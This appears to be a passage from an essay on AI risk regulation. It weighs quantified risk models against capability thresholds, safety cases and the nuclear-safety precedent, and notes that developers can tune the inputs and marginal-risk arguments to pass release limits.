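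Companies have practical reasons to hold back. SaferAI itself advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Publishing a number also creates legal exposure. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company's lawyers may still prefer the word "low" to a probability that outsiders can dispute. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested protecting companies that disclose risks in good faith. They also suggested giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies, since a full account of a scenario could help an attacker.

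### False precision and adjustable inputs

The best argument for the models is that they show where people disagree. In Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms, for example, respondents disagreed mainly about who would want to release one. Someone who saw only their overall estimates would not know whether to commission research on AI's abilities or on attackers' motives. Jackson and colleagues think building a model helps even before anyone adds numbers, because the modeller has to state assumptions and find bottlenecks.

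A diagram alone may not be enough, because the choice between safeguards and general defences can depend on whether AI multiplies the risk by two or by six, which a diagram can't show.

Critics worry about how people will use the numbers. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. More detail can make this worse. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants feared elaborate models with sparse data would give a false sense of accuracy. The usual remedy is to publish a range, but a single figure is easier to repeat, and readers tend to remember it instead.

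Defenders of risk models reply that a company that releases an AI model judges some level of risk acceptable, whether or not it puts a number on that risk. This is a good reason to write estimates down, but it doesn't make them reliable enough to base a release decision on.

A more serious worry is that the developer who wants to release the AI model often supplies the inputs to the risk model. In the hand calculation from Righetti's figures, lowering four of the factors by a fifth each cuts the annual chance of an epidemic with AI from 1.4% to 0.6%, and raising them by a fifth each increases it to 2.9%. Each change is small compared with Righetti's ranges, so a company facing a limit of 1% could get under it with inputs that a reviewer would struggle to call unreasonable.

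Qualitative ratings are easier to adjust than quantitative estimates, and the changes are harder to trace. Someone who changes a rating from "high" to "moderate" need not explain which step in the attack became less likely. With a quantitative model, an outside reviewer with access to the inputs can at least see when several of them have all changed in the direction that lowers the risk estimate. Reviewers may not have that access, since California allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though companies must describe the reason and keep the full version for five years.

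It would help if the developer committed to the inputs before seeing the total and someone independent checked them. Participants in the workshop thought that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit its model. They also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to compare independent models, but noted that governments with an interest in low estimates have put pressure on that panel.

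### Who decides how much harm is tolerable?

No model can determine how much risk is acceptable, and Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers. In one arrangement they describe, regulators set the limit, developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with the limit before allowing release.

The history of the state laws shows that calculation played little part in setting their limits. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the limit as more than 100 people. New York's earlier version also used 100 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Both final laws use 50. The change makes no difference to Righetti's model, because every epidemic in it is far larger than either limit. Legislators can properly choose a number this way, since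 that is their job, but there is a danger that a company or regulator will later present the choice as a technical result.

The baseline is another choice that can look technical. Suppose one company releases an AI model that raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 1.4%, and a second company releases an equally capable model a month later. The second model adds almost no risk compared with a world that already has the first. The first company might argue that its rival was about to release its model anyway. Each company could then report a marginal risk near zero, although together they added 1.2 percentage points.

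Some companies' policies already contain a version of this argument in "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern whether a company may advance its own models because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. At a meeting of the Code's signatories in July 2026, the EU's AI Office said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). California's definition of catastrophic risk also limits the argument. It excludes information that people can already get from a public source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't exclude dangerous advice just because a rival's chatbot also gives it.

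### Other ways to decide

A capability threshold with a safety margin is quicker to apply than a causal risk model and doesn't require an estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic. The EU's Code requires a margin that allows for weak testing, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that users might bypass. The size of that margin is still hard to choose. If a cautious developer lowered the trigger from Righetti's ten percentage points to five, the best estimate of the gain in the trial of novices (about two points) would fall below the trigger, but the upper limit (about nine) would exceed it. The developer would have to decide which figure to use, and would need some view of the harm to justify choosing five.

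A direct forecast takes less work than a causal model and can include routes to harm that a modeller forgot, but it is less useful for finding a weak assumption. The two methods can also produce very different estimates, as they did for computer worms. It is unclear which is better, so asking for both seems sensible.

Safety cases can draw on tests, mathematical proofs, risk models and other evidence. Touzet and colleagues object to using safety cases as a substitute for risk models. An author who sets out to prove that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't, and a persuasive argument can hide scenarios that nobody examined. Safety cases also often replace an untestable claim with a related testable one, and the two may differ.

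Another difficulty with putting probabilities on a safety case is that small doubts add up. If the conclusion needs 20 independent claims to be true, and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only 82% certain. To reach 99% overall, each claim would have to be 99.95% certain. Touzet and colleagues concede that a risk model also needs very reliable inputs to give an exact answer, but argue that the model can still be useful when its answer is inexact. It may be most sensible to use a risk model as evidence in a safety case and have a separate team look for scenarios missing from both.

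### The nuclear record

Nuclear regulators have used quantified risk models for about 50 years, and their experience is the main precedent for AI. Touzet and colleagues attribute part of the nuclear industry's improvement in safety to these models.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the first big model, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, but recommended using the method more widely. In January 1979 the Commission announced that it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of accidents as reliable. Two months later, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Traditional analysis had struggled to predict such accidents. According to Touzet and colleagues, the use of probabilistic models expanded significantly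 afterwards because they were better at representing interactions between failures and at finding the main contributors to risk. Regulators had good reason to doubt the overall figure, but still found the method useful for deciding which risks to examine.

This history suggests that risk models helped, but it doesn't measure the benefit. Nobody ran similar plants with and without risk models, and the industry changed its training, equipment and procedures in the same period. Reactor analysts also have component tests and operating records, which AI modellers mostly lack.

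Nuclear regulators also supplement probabilities with fixed tests that plants must pass. For example, a plant must show that emergency cooling would prevent core damage after a major pipe break, even if the most important safety system failed at the same time. Plants must pass this test even if such a break is unlikely.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies submarines against flooding, doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead supply evidence from observation, measurement or testing. So a demanding safety programme can certify its systems without the kind of model described here. But Navy engineers can test a hull and trace its material. For new technologies without such evidence, including lithium-ion batteries on submarines, analysts have used partly probabilistic methods to estimate fire risk and improve the design.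 In the evidence available, AI is currently much more like these technologies than like a hull.

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to combine the two approaches, with firm guarantees against the worst harms and probabilities for the rest. They acknowledge that developers can't yet verify an AI system well enough to give such guarantees, and call for research into provably safe systems.
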